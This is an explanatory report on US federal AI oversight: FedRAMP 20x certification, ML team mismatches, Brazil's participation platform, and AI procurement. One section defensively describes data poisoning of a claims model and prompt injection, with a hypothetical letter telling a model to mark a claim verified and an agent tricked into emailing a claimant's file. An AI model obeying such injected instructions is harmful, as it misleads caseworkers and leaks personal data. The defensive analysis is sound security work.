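The pilot had too few reviewers. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that companies submitted 26 complete packages and that staff finished reviewing only 13 before the phase ended in September 2025. The packages ranged in quality from extremely high to "terribly confusing". The largest group of applicants sold compliance software, so the first results may not be typical for the products agencies want to buy.

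### The 2026 rules and the first full certifications

FedRAMP released new rules in June 2026 and opened 20x to all companies that summer. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the rules become compulsory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and 11 June 2027 is the last day for new applications by the old route. Four classes, A to D, replace the old low, moderate and high levels.

Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gave the position at the start of November.

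| Class | Nearest old level | Full 20x certifications | Pilot 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 | None |
| B | Low | 0 | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | About 14 |
| D | High | 0 | None |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process. Perplexity, whose AI searches the web and writes answers with sources, holds the only full Class C certification. The government's marketplace dates the certification to 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026), but lists the service as first certified on 1 February, so it was already in the programme. Class C matters most to a benefits agency, because a system that holds claims would probably be rated moderate.

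Class A gives much less assurance. According to FedRAMP (2026), a company can apply with an ordinary commercial security audit, and once it has a federal customer it gets 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. *Files.com Is Now FedRAMP Certified* (2026) reports that the company received Class A 23 days after applications opened. An agency shouldn't rely on Class A alone when deciding whether to put claimants' medical evidence on a service.

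Class D is not yet open. FedRAMP planned to pilot it in late 2026 and open it in early 2027. FedRAMP (2026) lists a proposal for the pilot's requirements, published on 15 October.

In August 2025 GSA gave conversational AI services for federal workers priority for security approval and acknowledged that this would delay other projects. To qualify, a company had to show demand from at least five large agencies or get a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. Under FedRAMP's published criteria, it also had to guarantee that anything a model learned from a customer's data would stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise.

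Approval could take months even with priority. FedRAMP put ChatGPT on its priority list on 2 September 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced the product's approval at the moderate level on 27 April, nearly eight months later. The government was shut down for about six weeks of that time. A small company with a good fraud model but no chatbot would not have qualified for priority.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much agencies use the new services. Will quotes FedRAMP's statement that pilot services "have already seen wide-scale usage", but FedRAMP admitted at the time that it lacked the data to show this. By July 2026, FedRAMP had also stopped displaying how many agencies reuse each approval.

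### Which changes need a new assessment

Under the old rules, a company had to request permission for significant changes. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that an answer took 4 to 12 months, long enough for a language model to become obsolete. The new rules mostly replace permission with notice. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes to services in Classes B to D as follows.

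| Type of change | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change of class | Get a new assessment | Moving a whole service from Class B to Class C |
| Transformative | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the result | A new AI feature that trains on federal data or passes it to another company |
| Adaptive | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
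| Routine | Nothing | Normal patches and small improvements |

Only a change of class automatically requires a completely new assessment. Before a transformative change, the company should have an outside assessor review any security decisions that need human judgement. In an emergency, it can make the change first and do the paperwork later. FedRAMP can demand advance approval only as part of a formal agreement, such as a plan to correct earlier failings.

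These categories are sensible for protecting data, because agencies get six weeks' warning of a step as serious as training on federal records. The categories are less useful for noticing changes in behaviour. An agency that uses an approved AI service to summarise claims could learn that the service has a new model only two weeks after the change. If the company regards frequent small updates as part of its normal development cycle, it might classify them as routine and send no notice. Agencies therefore need to rerun their own test questions on a schedule, whether or not a notice has arrived.

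The company also decides which category a change belongs to. Draft guidance from FedRAMP in May 2025 made the company "solely responsible" for this decision. The 2026 rules require it to keep records of its reasoning, which FedRAMP can ask to see. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* states that the agency official who signs the ATO is expected to allow for the risk that the service will change without prior approval. The official therefore accepts the company's way of managing changes as well as the system that the assessor saw.

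### Does faster approval mean weaker review?

Critics thought FedRAMP's reviews were too weak even before 20x. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes the approval of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. For years Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected information moving between servers. FedRAMP approved the product even though government reviewers had reported in late 2024 a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

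Dudley and Burke also object that companies hire and pay the assessors who examine them. In theory the agencies provide a second check, but the investigation found that they often lack the staff for a thorough review, so the system relies on the companies' claims and on those assessors. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the 2024 policy behind the reform, told Dudley and Burke that when something goes wrong the public doesn't expect FedRAMP "to say they're just a paper-pusher".

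FedRAMP is short of staff. Its budget fell when temporary pandemic-relief money ran out. It began fiscal 2026 with nearly ten unfilled posts during a federal hiring freeze, and said its biggest risk was failing to hire and keep qualified people. The new rules also leave more to the companies, which, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, largely define and justify their own security methods.

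FedRAMP's managers reply that the slow reviews were also poor. In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, FedRAMP's director and chief of staff present 20x as a move from assessment at one point in time to persistent assurance. FedRAMP says approval by the old route rests mainly on "a review of filed paperwork". A document can be out of date a week after it is signed, while a daily automated test can catch a setting changed the night before. For Class C, a company must check each indicator with at least two automated methods, and from January 2027 an independent assessor must review every indicator at least once a year.

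Both sides can cite the Microsoft case. FedRAMP approved a product its own reviewers doubted, but it did so under the old process, and years of review didn't settle the doubts. Slowness by itself evidently added little safety. Daily tests should be better at finding ordinary lapses such as missing patches, but they are less likely to reveal a bad design that nobody thought to test. To catch bad designs, the government needs experienced people who can ask awkward questions and refuse approval if the answers are poor.

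It also needs agency staff to read the test results. In June 2026, GAO told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). If agencies that size have gaps in monitoring, more detailed test results may go unread. The full 20x certifications are only months old, so there is not yet a record of break-ins to show which route is safer.

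### Classified and disconnected networks

FedRAMP doesn't cover national security systems, which follow a stricter version of the same framework. For these systems, staff keep the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate and choose controls for each. The Department of Defense also has its own levels for cloud services, the highest of which covers information classified up to Secret.

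Many classified networks have no connection to the internet, which makes ordinary software work slow. A data scientist can't download a missing library. Someone has to bring in the model and all the software it needs, usually through a controlled transfer point where staff scan the files. A model file can be very large, and a scanner that looks for known viruses can't detect tampering with the model's parameters. The people who install and maintain the system need security clearances, and the computers must be in an approved building.

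Updates go through the same process. If a supplier releases a new version every month and each transfer takes six weeks, the network always runs a version at least six weeks old. Faults are also harder to report and diagnose, because the automatic reports that suppliers normally rely on can't leave the network, and an engineer without a clearance can't look at the input that caused the fault.

A model trained on secret images may retain secret details, so the agency would normally have to treat the model as secret too. It could not then move the model to an unclassified network, where more people would find it useful. For the same reason, the model's outputs need review before they leave the classified network.

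Isolation helps the approving official because nobody outside can suddenly change the model, so the version in use matches the approved one for longer. The model can still become less accurate as conditions change. For example, a model that recognises vehicles in satellite images will get worse when an adversary repaints them, and it can't be corrected until the next transfer.

### Attacks that ordinary controls miss

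Most security controls are meant to stop people from doing things they don't have permission to do. But attacks on a model's integrity often use permissions that everyone has, such as permission to submit a form.

An attacker can poison the training data. Suppose a fraud ring files 300 false claims that share some unusual feature, and staff check none of them. If the data scientist treats unchecked claims as correct, the next model learns to associate that feature with honest claims. Access controls don't detect the attack because every record entered the database through the proper channel. Random checks, which the agency needs anyway to measure its errors, can also help detect poisoning. If staff check a random 1% of all claims, they can expect to find three of the 300, which may be enough to prompt an investigator to look further. Attackers can also poison public data or ready-made models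 before the agency downloads them.

Attackers can also manipulate a model's inputs without tampering with the model itself. People who learn that a large gap between declared and reported earnings raises a score will keep the gap small. Small changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a model misidentify an object. Limits on repeated queries make it harder to find such weaknesses by trial and error, but a persistent fraudster can still learn from which claims get paid.

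Language models have their own weakness, called prompt injection. They receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, and can't reliably separate the two. Someone could submit a claim with a letter containing an instruction to the model to describe the claim as already verified. A virus scanner would pass the letter because it contains only words. Filters catch many such letters, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of them and someone sends 500 different ones, about five will get through.

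The damage a hostile letter can cause depends on what the software can do. If the software only writes summaries, the letter may mislead a caseworker about one claim. An agent, a model that can use other software to carry out a task, could do much more harm. If it had access to claimants' records and an email account, the letter might get it to send one person's file to someone else. The agent would be using its own valid account, so its actions would be logged as an authorised user reading a record and sending a message.

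The most dependable protection is to limit an agent's permissions. An agent that handles one claim needs access to that claim, not to the other 100,000 that month. It can draft a letter for a caseworker to send, and a separate program with fixed rules can reject any change to bank details. These limits make agents slower and less useful, so managers will be under pressure to relax them. The official who signs the authorization to operate (ATO) would do well to treat each relaxation as a significant change.

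### NIST's controls for AI

In March 2025, NIST published a classification of attacks on machine learning that covers poisoning, manipulated inputs and prompt injection, and discusses the limits of the known defences. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of "control overlays" for AI, each of which adapts controls from its existing catalogue to a particular kind of system. The proposal covered generative assistants, predictive models such as the claims model, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers who build AI systems.

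Building on the catalogue of security controls is practical because officials and assessors already know it. A control that protects software from tampering can also cover the model's parameters and training data. The rule that users get only the access they need can apply to an agent. Requirements to keep logs can include the model's inputs and outputs, although these logs would contain a lot of personal information and might need their own privacy notice.

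Some of the new threats don't fit a yes-or-no check. An assessor can establish whether the agency encrypts its database, but a model's resistance to hostile instructions is a matter of degree and can change with the next version. If a test showed that 1% of attacks succeed, the official would have to decide whether that is acceptable for the system. That rate may well be acceptable for a tool that summarises public guidance, but it is far too high for an agent that can alter payments.

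## Gaps between the people who build, integrate and operate a model

The security plan for the claims model has to describe the whole system, but probably nobody at the agency knows all of it. The data scientist knows what data the model was trained on, the software engineer knows which programs feed it, and the operators know the machines it runs on. The 2019 position paper only gave examples of the mismatches that can result, but an interview study by some of the same researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) counted mismatches.

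### What 20 practitioners reported

For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya interviewed 20 people who had developed or deployed ML-enabled systems for real use. In one-hour interviews between November 2019 and July 2020, they asked each person for examples of mismatches, the consequences, and the information that would have prevented the mismatches.

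An example counted only if someone had made a wrong assumption about part of the system and shared information would have avoided the problem. The researchers left out problems within one group's own work, such as engineers using different versions of Python, and problems that information can't solve, such as having too little training data. If the claims model ran slowly because nobody had told the data scientist about the agency's old server, that would count, but not if everyone knew about the server and the agency couldn't afford a new one. Two researchers applied the test separately to each passage, and a third helped settle disagreements.

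They found 140 mismatches. One mismatch can have several causes, so they recorded up to three missing pieces of information for each, 232 in total, which the table breaks down.

| What the missing information was about | Share | Most common gap within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and test data, level with specifications |
| Operating environment | 16% | Logs, user feedback and other measurements from live use |
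| Task and purpose | 15% | The goals the model was meant to serve |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where the data were collected |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools |
| Live data | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data |
| Training data | 6% | The steps that turned raw data into training data |

One software engineer could never get the data scientists to describe the components they had built or suggest a test that would reproduce their results. Without either, an engineer can install a model but can't tell whether it still works as it did for the people who trained it. Even when data scientists handed over test data, it was often unsuitable. Engineers need normal, unusual and faulty inputs, and a range of acceptable outputs because a model's results are uncertain.

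A data scientist described the opposite problem, in which operators would report a bad prediction and ask the data scientists to investigate, but they couldn't reproduce it without the input that had caused it. In a benefits agency that input would be somebody's claim, so the operators might need legal permission to pass it on. Missing measurements from live use were the most common gap, accounting for 20 of the 232.

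### Differences between the roles

The researchers then sent a survey to the interviewees, who passed it on to colleagues. They got 31 responses, 15 of them from interviewees. Respondents rated how important it was to share each of 34 kinds of information. On most items nearly everyone chose "important" or "very important". The table shows how many chose either rating for some of the items on which the roles differed.

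| Information | Data scientists (16) | Software engineers (10) | Operators and managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures used to evaluate the model | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Rate at which live data arrive | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Machine configuration the model needs | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Version of the training data | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Measurements from live use | 13 | 9 | 3 |

Lewis and colleagues suggest that such differences in priorities may contribute to mismatches. This is plausible, because people are less likely to pass on facts they think unimportant, but the groups are too small to show it. Two engineers and no data scientists gave evaluation measures a low rating. If the two low raters had been picked at random from these 26 people, both would have been engineers about 14% of the time.

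The low ratings for the version of the training data are more worrying, because an agency needs that information to compare an old model fairly with a new one. Operators and managers also gave measurements from live use a fairly low rating, although interviewees had often mentioned that these were missing. The researchers attribute this rating to the small number of operators in the survey. They had asked interviewees to suggest people in all three roles, and most could not name an operations person on their team.

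### Limits of the study

All the interviewees were people the researchers already knew through work, and most were data scientists. The researchers tried to compensate by asking them about information they had failed to provide as well as information they had not received, but an operator might still have given a different account.

The study counted only problems that communication would have prevented, so its 140 examples can't show whether poor communication stops more projects than lack of data, money or legal permission. The percentages also don't measure harm. An engineer might lose an afternoon to a missing programming-language version, while a misunderstanding about the model's purpose could waste a year.

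The position paper expected the three roles to sit in separate organisations especially in the public sector. The study did not test this, because it did not compare government with firms, but its interviews offer one clue. Rewriting a model in another programming language seemed to be common mainly among interviewees from government, where outside contractors develop the models. Rewriting can change a model's results, and one engineer traced strange failures to differences in how R and Python handle decimal numbers.

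These gaps also occur within a single firm. *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026), which analysed videos of leaders in the field, found tension between managers who expect results for the company and data scientists who work like researchers. It recommends that data scientists write more reports, based on business goals instead of technical measures. A government contractor has the same difficulty, and may also have no regular contact with the people who will use the model.

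### Descriptors and detection rules

The interviews were meant to find out which facts teams should write down. SEI proposes recording these facts in machine-readable descriptors, which are files with fixed fields for each part of the system. The descriptor for a trained model might list its version, its input format and the memory it needs. People can use the descriptors as a checklist, and an agency can use them to decide what to ask a contractor for. A program can also compare the fields and report a mismatch when their values break a rule.

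Suppose the data scientist records that the claims model needs 24 GB of memory. The engineer records that the data pipeline, the software that turns claims into model inputs, needs 10 GB. The operators record that the server has 32 GB. The rule is:

mismatch if model memory + pipeline memory > server memory

Together the two programs need 24 + 10 = 34, which is more than the server's 32. Either program would fit by itself, so the data scientist and the engineer could each test their own part successfully, and the failure would appear only when both ran together. If the descriptors are filled in, software can find the problem before anyone installs anything.

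Other rules keep running after launch. Lewis and colleagues proposed one that compares the training data with live data using a chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts differ from expected ones. Suppose 80% of the claims in the training data came on paper and 20% online. In the next 1,000 live claims, the agency would expect 800 on paper and 200 online, but it gets 400 and 600. The statistic is

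χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = (400 − 800)² / 800 + (600 − 200)² / 200 = 200 + 800 = 1,000

With two categories, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 1,000 shows that the mix has changed.

The threshold of 3.84 doesn't suit a large agency, however. With 100,000 claims a month, the statistic would pass it if the share of claims made online rose from 20% to 20.25%. Staff would soon ignore alarms triggered by changes that small, so the rule should also specify how large a change has to be before anyone needs to look at it.

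### Mismatches that the rules miss

A rule can only use what people have recorded. If the data scientist measured the 24 GB while scoring one claim at a time, but the operators score them in batches of 1,000, the real figure may be much higher. The descriptors could also go out of date when someone replaces the server or retrains the model.

Two fields can have the same format but different meanings. Suppose the data scientist uses "claim date" to mean the day the claimant signed the form, while the engineer uses it to mean the day a clerk entered it. A check that compares only formats would miss the difference, and the model would receive the wrong date for every claim entered after the day it was signed.

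The chi-square rule tests a batch of cases, so it can't identify a single unusual claim. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a set of data-checking tools, separates drift detection, which tests whole batches, from out-of-distribution detection, which tests single cases. An agency may need both. Like other checks on inputs, neither would detect a change in the law.

Rules are least useful for the 15% of missing information that concerned task and purpose. A descriptor can include the model's goal, but software can't tell whether the people who wrote and read it understood it the same way. One data scientist in the interviews described being given a lot of data and told to "do some data science to it". The descriptors for that project could be complete and consistent even if nobody needed the model.

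### From recording facts to negotiating tests

SEI later built a free tool for filling in, sharing and checking descriptors. SEI's *TEC* uses eight, covering the system's context, raw data, data pipeline, training data, trained model, development environment, production environment, and the data the model receives in production. The 2019 plan by Lewis and colleagues was to detect two or three mismatches automatically in a single project. That would show that detection is possible, but showing that it saves projects would require comparing teams that use the tool with teams that don't.

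*MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023) later proposed Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt"), in which the people who will build a model first negotiate its requirements with those who will use it or own the system around it. The developers then train and test the model until it beats an agreed baseline. Both sides negotiate again about requirements beyond accuracy, such as fairness or running costs, and the developers test for those too. Finally, software produces a report of the results for everyone.

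*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) added a way to turn vague requests into tests. Suppose an official asks for a claims model that is "fast enough". The teams might agree that when 5,000 claims arrive overnight, the model must score all of them on the agency's own server before 7 a.m. The data scientist then knows which machine the model must run on, the engineer has a test to run, and the operators know what to measure after launch.

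According to the documentation for version 2.6.0 of MLTE, negotiation now continues throughout development. The teams record their agreements on a "negotiation card" and can take sample tests from a shared catalogue. They keep the test code, data and results so people who receive the model can repeat the tests or add their own. That would have solved the problem of the engineer who could not reproduce the data scientists' results.

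The US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center helped develop MLTE and uses it. Lewis (2024), in *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, reported "very positive feedback and results" but gave no figures. Lewis's slides also describe how the Department of Defense splits testing among separate organisations. The contractor tests the model, developmental testers check the system that contains it, and operational testers try that system in the field. If the operational testers find a fault in the model, the model may have to go back through every stage.

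Lewis's project, Continuum, extends MLTE so that government testers can rerun the contractor's tests and build on them. It has a sensible measure of success, the time between the end of developmental testing and the end of operational testing. The department still had work to do on this in 2025. The *2025 Annual Report* of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, says the office was working with the armed services to "prioritize integrated testing".

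SEI's *Artificial Intelligence Engineering* blog presents Portend, a free set of tools that simulates changes in data and identifies which measures would detect them once a model is in use. With such tools, the data scientist could choose a suitable alarm before handing over the model, instead of leaving the operators to guess.

### A shared list of qualities to test

Contractors often find it hard to tell which of an agency's requirements apply to the model itself and which only the whole system can meet. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*. They started with 163 qualities listed in three international standards and two earlier studies, merged duplicates, and removed those that nobody could test on a component alone. The remaining 30 qualities, in seven groups, are now part of MLTE.

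One standard includes "co-existence", the ability to share a machine with other software without harming it. A contractor can't test this without the agency's other software. But if the agency's server has 32 GB of memory and the pipeline uses 10 GB, the contractor can test whether the model stays below the remaining 22 GB. Someone at the agency has to work out that limit and tell the contractor.

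A survey of practitioners from a government technology centre, a research institute and a large industrial organisation in August and September 2025 received 22 complete responses. When asked what they test or should test, respondents mentioned accuracy and similar measures far more than anything else, in about 19% of 128 answers. More than half knew little or nothing about the idea of quality attributes. They rated portability (moving a model to other machines) and replaceability (swapping it for another model) among the five least important qualities, though an agency might consider them more important after a contractor has left.

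All 22 agreed with the researchers' statement that considering these qualities would reveal more problems before launch. This is evidence that practitioners like the idea, but not that it works. Lewis and colleagues plan a larger evaluation, a study of people using the list within MLTE, and a similar list for data.

### Brazil's participation platform

In one Brazilian project, three organisations each held part of the necessary information. Brasil Participativo is a government website where people propose public policies and vote on them. It had gathered more than 60,000 proposals by March 2026, too many for officials to read, and a team set out to build a model to sort them by theme.

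*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) follows this work from January 2025 to March 2026 through 43 project documents and interviews with six participants. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira and Rocha, 2025) describes the data and experiments in more detail. The table shows who was involved.

| Organisation | What it knew or controlled | What it lacked |
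|---|---|---|
| National body for social participation, which owns the platform | Political priorities and the purpose of the consultations | A clear idea of what the model would produce and who would use it |
| Delivery team, funded by an agreement between public bodies and including university researchers | The model and its test results | Regular live data, some of the rules behind the data, and a definition of "good enough" |
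| State-owned IT company, which hosts the platform | The production machines and database | A full specification of what the model would need, which nobody had written |

Ferreira and colleagues reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from the documents. The team had written down only 38 of these as requirements or criteria, and none of the 17 criteria for the project's success was among them.

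#### No agreed purpose or categories

The participation body had not asked for AI, and the agreed work plan did not include it. The delivery team offered it, and the body's director recalled that the body "just gave the OK". The team thought officials might use the themes in reports, or the platform might use them to recommend proposals to citizens, but nobody decided how either service would work.

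It was also unclear who could choose the themes. A draft list passed between the participation body, the developers and the moderators. When it seemed nearly finished, someone on the business side rejected it as not at all what they wanted. The team eventually adapted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. The director considered it merely the best available and complained that it was in the administration's language instead of the citizens'.

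Even then, people had different ideas about the output. The director said almost every proposal involves several policies and, when the interviewer showed a table of results, asked whether proposals could have only one tag. An engineer said the team had limited the output to two categories for simplicity. Showing people a sample of results early on would have revealed this disagreement with much less effort than training a model first.

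#### Old data and unreliable labels

One interviewee told Ferreira and Rocha that getting access to the database for the first time took six to eight months. The team mainly received its data as a file, with no version number, agreed format or record of origin. The file grew once, in April 2025, from about 800 proposals to about 10,000, and then stayed the same. The platform recorded 8,647 new proposals between March and October. A chi-square rule could not have detected changes, because the team had no regular supply of live data to compare with the file.

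Experts had little time to label proposals, so the team used a language model, which labelled 10,186 of them in about 95 minutes. The team used these labels as the reference for six months before three experts independently labelled a sample of 200 proposals. At least two experts agreed on the label for 159 of these, and the model's label matched theirs for only half of the 159.

The experiments also show why testing each part separately isn't enough. Some themes had more than a thousand examples and others only a few, so the team tried one model for common themes and another for rare ones. Each scored above 75% on its own themes. In a simulation of real use, where every proposal went to the first model before it could reach the second, accuracy fell to 53%, compared with 66% for a single ordinary model. The first model was too confident and kept proposals that it should have passed on. The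 test labels seem to have come from the language model too, so even the 66% only measures agreement with unreliable labels.

#### Problems that appeared at the handover

When the team connected the model to the platform, the product side expected three categories, each with a score, but received one category with three scores. The team had also developed the model on laboratory machines with graphics processors, which speed up such software. The production machines had none, so the developers had to make the model run on ordinary processors.

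Descriptors could have caught both problems, because a program can compare output formats and hardware. Both cases would pass SEI's test for a mismatch, but other obstacles would not. The team lacked the credentials to write its results into a production table, and knowing this did not give it access. The coordinator described long negotiations with the IT company over graphics processors, but an integration with WhatsApp reportedly got a contract quickly once a new administration made it a priority.

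This account comes mostly from the delivery team. The lead researcher worked on the model and conducted the interviews, and five of the six interviewees were on the delivery side. None came from the IT company, which may have had good security or budget reasons for what looked like delay. The documents still support the main points, because the team produced them before anyone knew how the project would turn out.

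People used the word "production" to mean different things. In 2025, Ferreira and Rocha referred to a recent production service, but the later study found no evidence that the theme model had gone into use on the platform the IT company maintains. Some participants considered a model running in the laboratory to be in production already. Nobody had measured whether it was useful to officials or citizens. The moderators, who were meant to provide a comparison for another model, never sent the developers any feedback.

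Ferreira and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility for some decisions before modelling starts. One person should be responsible for the categories, and a sponsor should have enough authority to obtain machines and access from other organisations. The people who write the proposals should have a way to comment. The developers and the experts should also agree on a sample to review and a pass mark. For example, they might agree that the agency will use the claims model only if investigators find errors in at least a quarter of the first 200 claims it flags. Data scientists, engineers and operators can all understand that condition, and a contractor can't claim to have met it with a good score on old data.

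## Buying models and controlling suppliers' changes

Contractors worked on 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which agencies reported who did the development. A pass mark like the one for the claims model binds these contractors only if the agency puts it in a contract. The agency also knows less about a model built by someone else. If it built the model itself, its data scientist can look up which years of claims are in the training data and when the model last changed. A supplier may treat these facts as trade secrets, and may change the model for all its customers at the same time.

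The 72% includes both projects in which contractors worked alongside agency staff and products agencies bought ready-made, so it doesn't measure how much control agencies have given up.

### From the budget request to renewal

If the benefits agency wants to buy the claims model in the fiscal year that begins in October 2028, it has to start on the budget request about 18 months earlier. The dates in the table are illustrative.

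| Date | Step | What the agency has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | Budget request | The likely price, including monitoring, retraining and staff to check flagged claims |
| October 2028 | Money becomes available | Whether the need and the estimate still hold |
| Winter | Market research and call for bids | What the model must achieve, who owns what, and which tests it must pass |
| Spring 2029 | Comparison of bids and award | Which model works best on the agency's own claims |
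| Summer | Trial and security approval | Whether the whole system works on the agency's machines |
| Autumn | Daily use | How the agency will learn of changes and test them |
| Autumn 2030 | Renewal | Whether to stay, renegotiate or move to another supplier |

The model goes into use two and a half years after someone made a rough estimate of its price. If Congress passes the budget late, as it often does, agencies run on temporary funding that usually rules out new projects, which delays the purchase further.

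The quickest way to buy is from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers and prices run by the General Services Administration (GSA). If nothing in the catalogue fits, the agency can award a new contract. A fixed price works when the agency can describe exactly what it is buying, but nobody knows what precision a model can reach on the agency's claims until someone has tried. A contract that reimburses the supplier's costs allows for that uncertainty, but the agency pays even if the model turns out to be useless.

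The agency can reduce the risk by running a small paid trial. It can have each bidder's model rank the same past claims, withhold the outcomes from the bidders, and count how many wrong claims each model ranks near the top. It could run the models in a secure research environment. A supplier's score on another agency's data is a poor substitute, for the same reasons that old test results are.

OMB's April 2025 memorandum is the main federal guidance on buying AI. It tells agencies to write terms that make it easier to change supplier, such as rights to move data and models. It also tells them to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. Each agency has to turn this advice into contract language.

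### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. It draws on 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and on interviews with the officials involved.

Some agencies started with a problem and looked for a supplier. In other cases, a company offered a capability the agency had not formally requested. Such an offer can be useful, but an agency that never wrote down its needs has nothing to test the product against. Brazil's participation platform had the same difficulty.

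Agencies also had to choose between buying AI as a product and buying it as a service. A product that the agency installs stays the same until the agency updates it. A service is easier to start using because the supplier provides outputs continuously and maintains the machines, but the supplier can also replace the model.

To develop more advanced AI, some agencies used "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual purchasing regulations. These agreements allow freer negotiation but don't automatically include the standard protections, so the agency has to remember to ask for each one.

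An agency's rights to a supplier's technology depend partly on who paid to develop it. An agency that funded the work may obtain rights to the resulting data and software, while one that bought a commercial product generally gets a licence. Executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable and began to consolidate purchasing in GSA. These changes should make buying faster, but they will probably leave more agencies with few rights beyond a licence.

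GAO grouped the agencies' difficulties, including costs and a lack of expertise, into six areas and found them at all five agencies it asked (the four above and the Department of Commerce). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the auditors first picked the difficulties that most of the agencies had mentioned and then asked the rest to confirm them, and people rarely deny having a problem with costs. The 13 purchases were also not a random sample. GAO chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because their AI purchasing was relatively mature, so less experienced agencies may well be worse off.

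OMB wanted agencies to share what they learned through an online repository built by GSA, but GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. Officials said they were not prepared to share lessons because their policies didn't require them to collect any. If Veterans Affairs negotiated a good clause on testing, Homeland Security might never hear of it and would have to start again with the same supplier, which would know what it had already agreed to. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies.

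### How AI reaches city governments

Cities have less bargaining power and often lack technical staff who could build an alternative. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and checked the interviews against the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, and five had no capacity to develop their own.

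The cities bought AI under the same general rules that cover pencils and school buses. Under these rules, purchases below a set cost get little scrutiny. Suppose a city reviews technology purchases above $10,000. A department that buys 40 subscriptions to a writing assistant at $20 a month would spend $9,600 a year and avoid the review. A free tool would also avoid it, no matter what the department used it for.

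Price is a poor guide to how much harm an AI tool could do, so price thresholds for reviewing purchases suit AI less well than supplies such as pencils. A free chatbot that a social worker uses to summarise notes about a child could do far more damage than an expensive program that plans snowplough routes. A city could fix this by reviewing software according to its intended use, but someone would have to notice when staff started using a free tool.

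Some cities had added questions about AI to their purchasing procedures. Johnson and colleagues found that employees still knew less about the products than suppliers did and had trouble getting suppliers to agree to further requests, and that it was unclear who should look after a system once the city had bought it. Cities have tried to improve their position by joining the Government AI Coalition, which local governments founded to gain more influence over AI.

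The researchers recruited through personal contacts and ended up mostly with large cities. They didn't interview suppliers, who might have explained some refusals. A town of 20,000 people probably has even less influence over a national software company than the cities in the study.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA has more bargaining power than any city because so many federal purchases go through its contracts. Its clause on large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Under the general procedure described in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), new contracts must follow the changed rules from their effective date. The contracting officer, who signs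 for the government, decides whether to add the changes to existing contracts, so an agency with an older contract may not have the new rights.

#### What the clause covers

The General Services Administration's (GSA) AI contract clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar tool and government data go into or come out of it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It does not apply if the contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems, or if a product includes one that the government neither requires nor uses.

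The clause does not cover the claims model, because it is not a language model, even though its errors could lead investigators to visit someone's home. The benefits agency would have to negotiate similar terms for that model itself. The clause would cover a tool that summarises the medical letters attached to claims, if the agency bought it through GSA.

#### Data and ownership

GSA divides the material in a contract between the supplier and the government. The supplier keeps its "Background Data", which includes content and other intellectual property that it had before the contract or developed independently. Government data include what staff submit and what the model produces from it, but not technical information that the system generates about itself.

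The June 2026 draft of the clause prohibited suppliers from training or fine-tuning models on government data (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). But a supplier can learn about an agency without using its documents. If an agency's fraud team suddenly asks hundreds of questions about one chain of care homes, a log of the times and topics could reveal an investigation. The final clause therefore defines "government usage context" as records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it may be doing out of public view.

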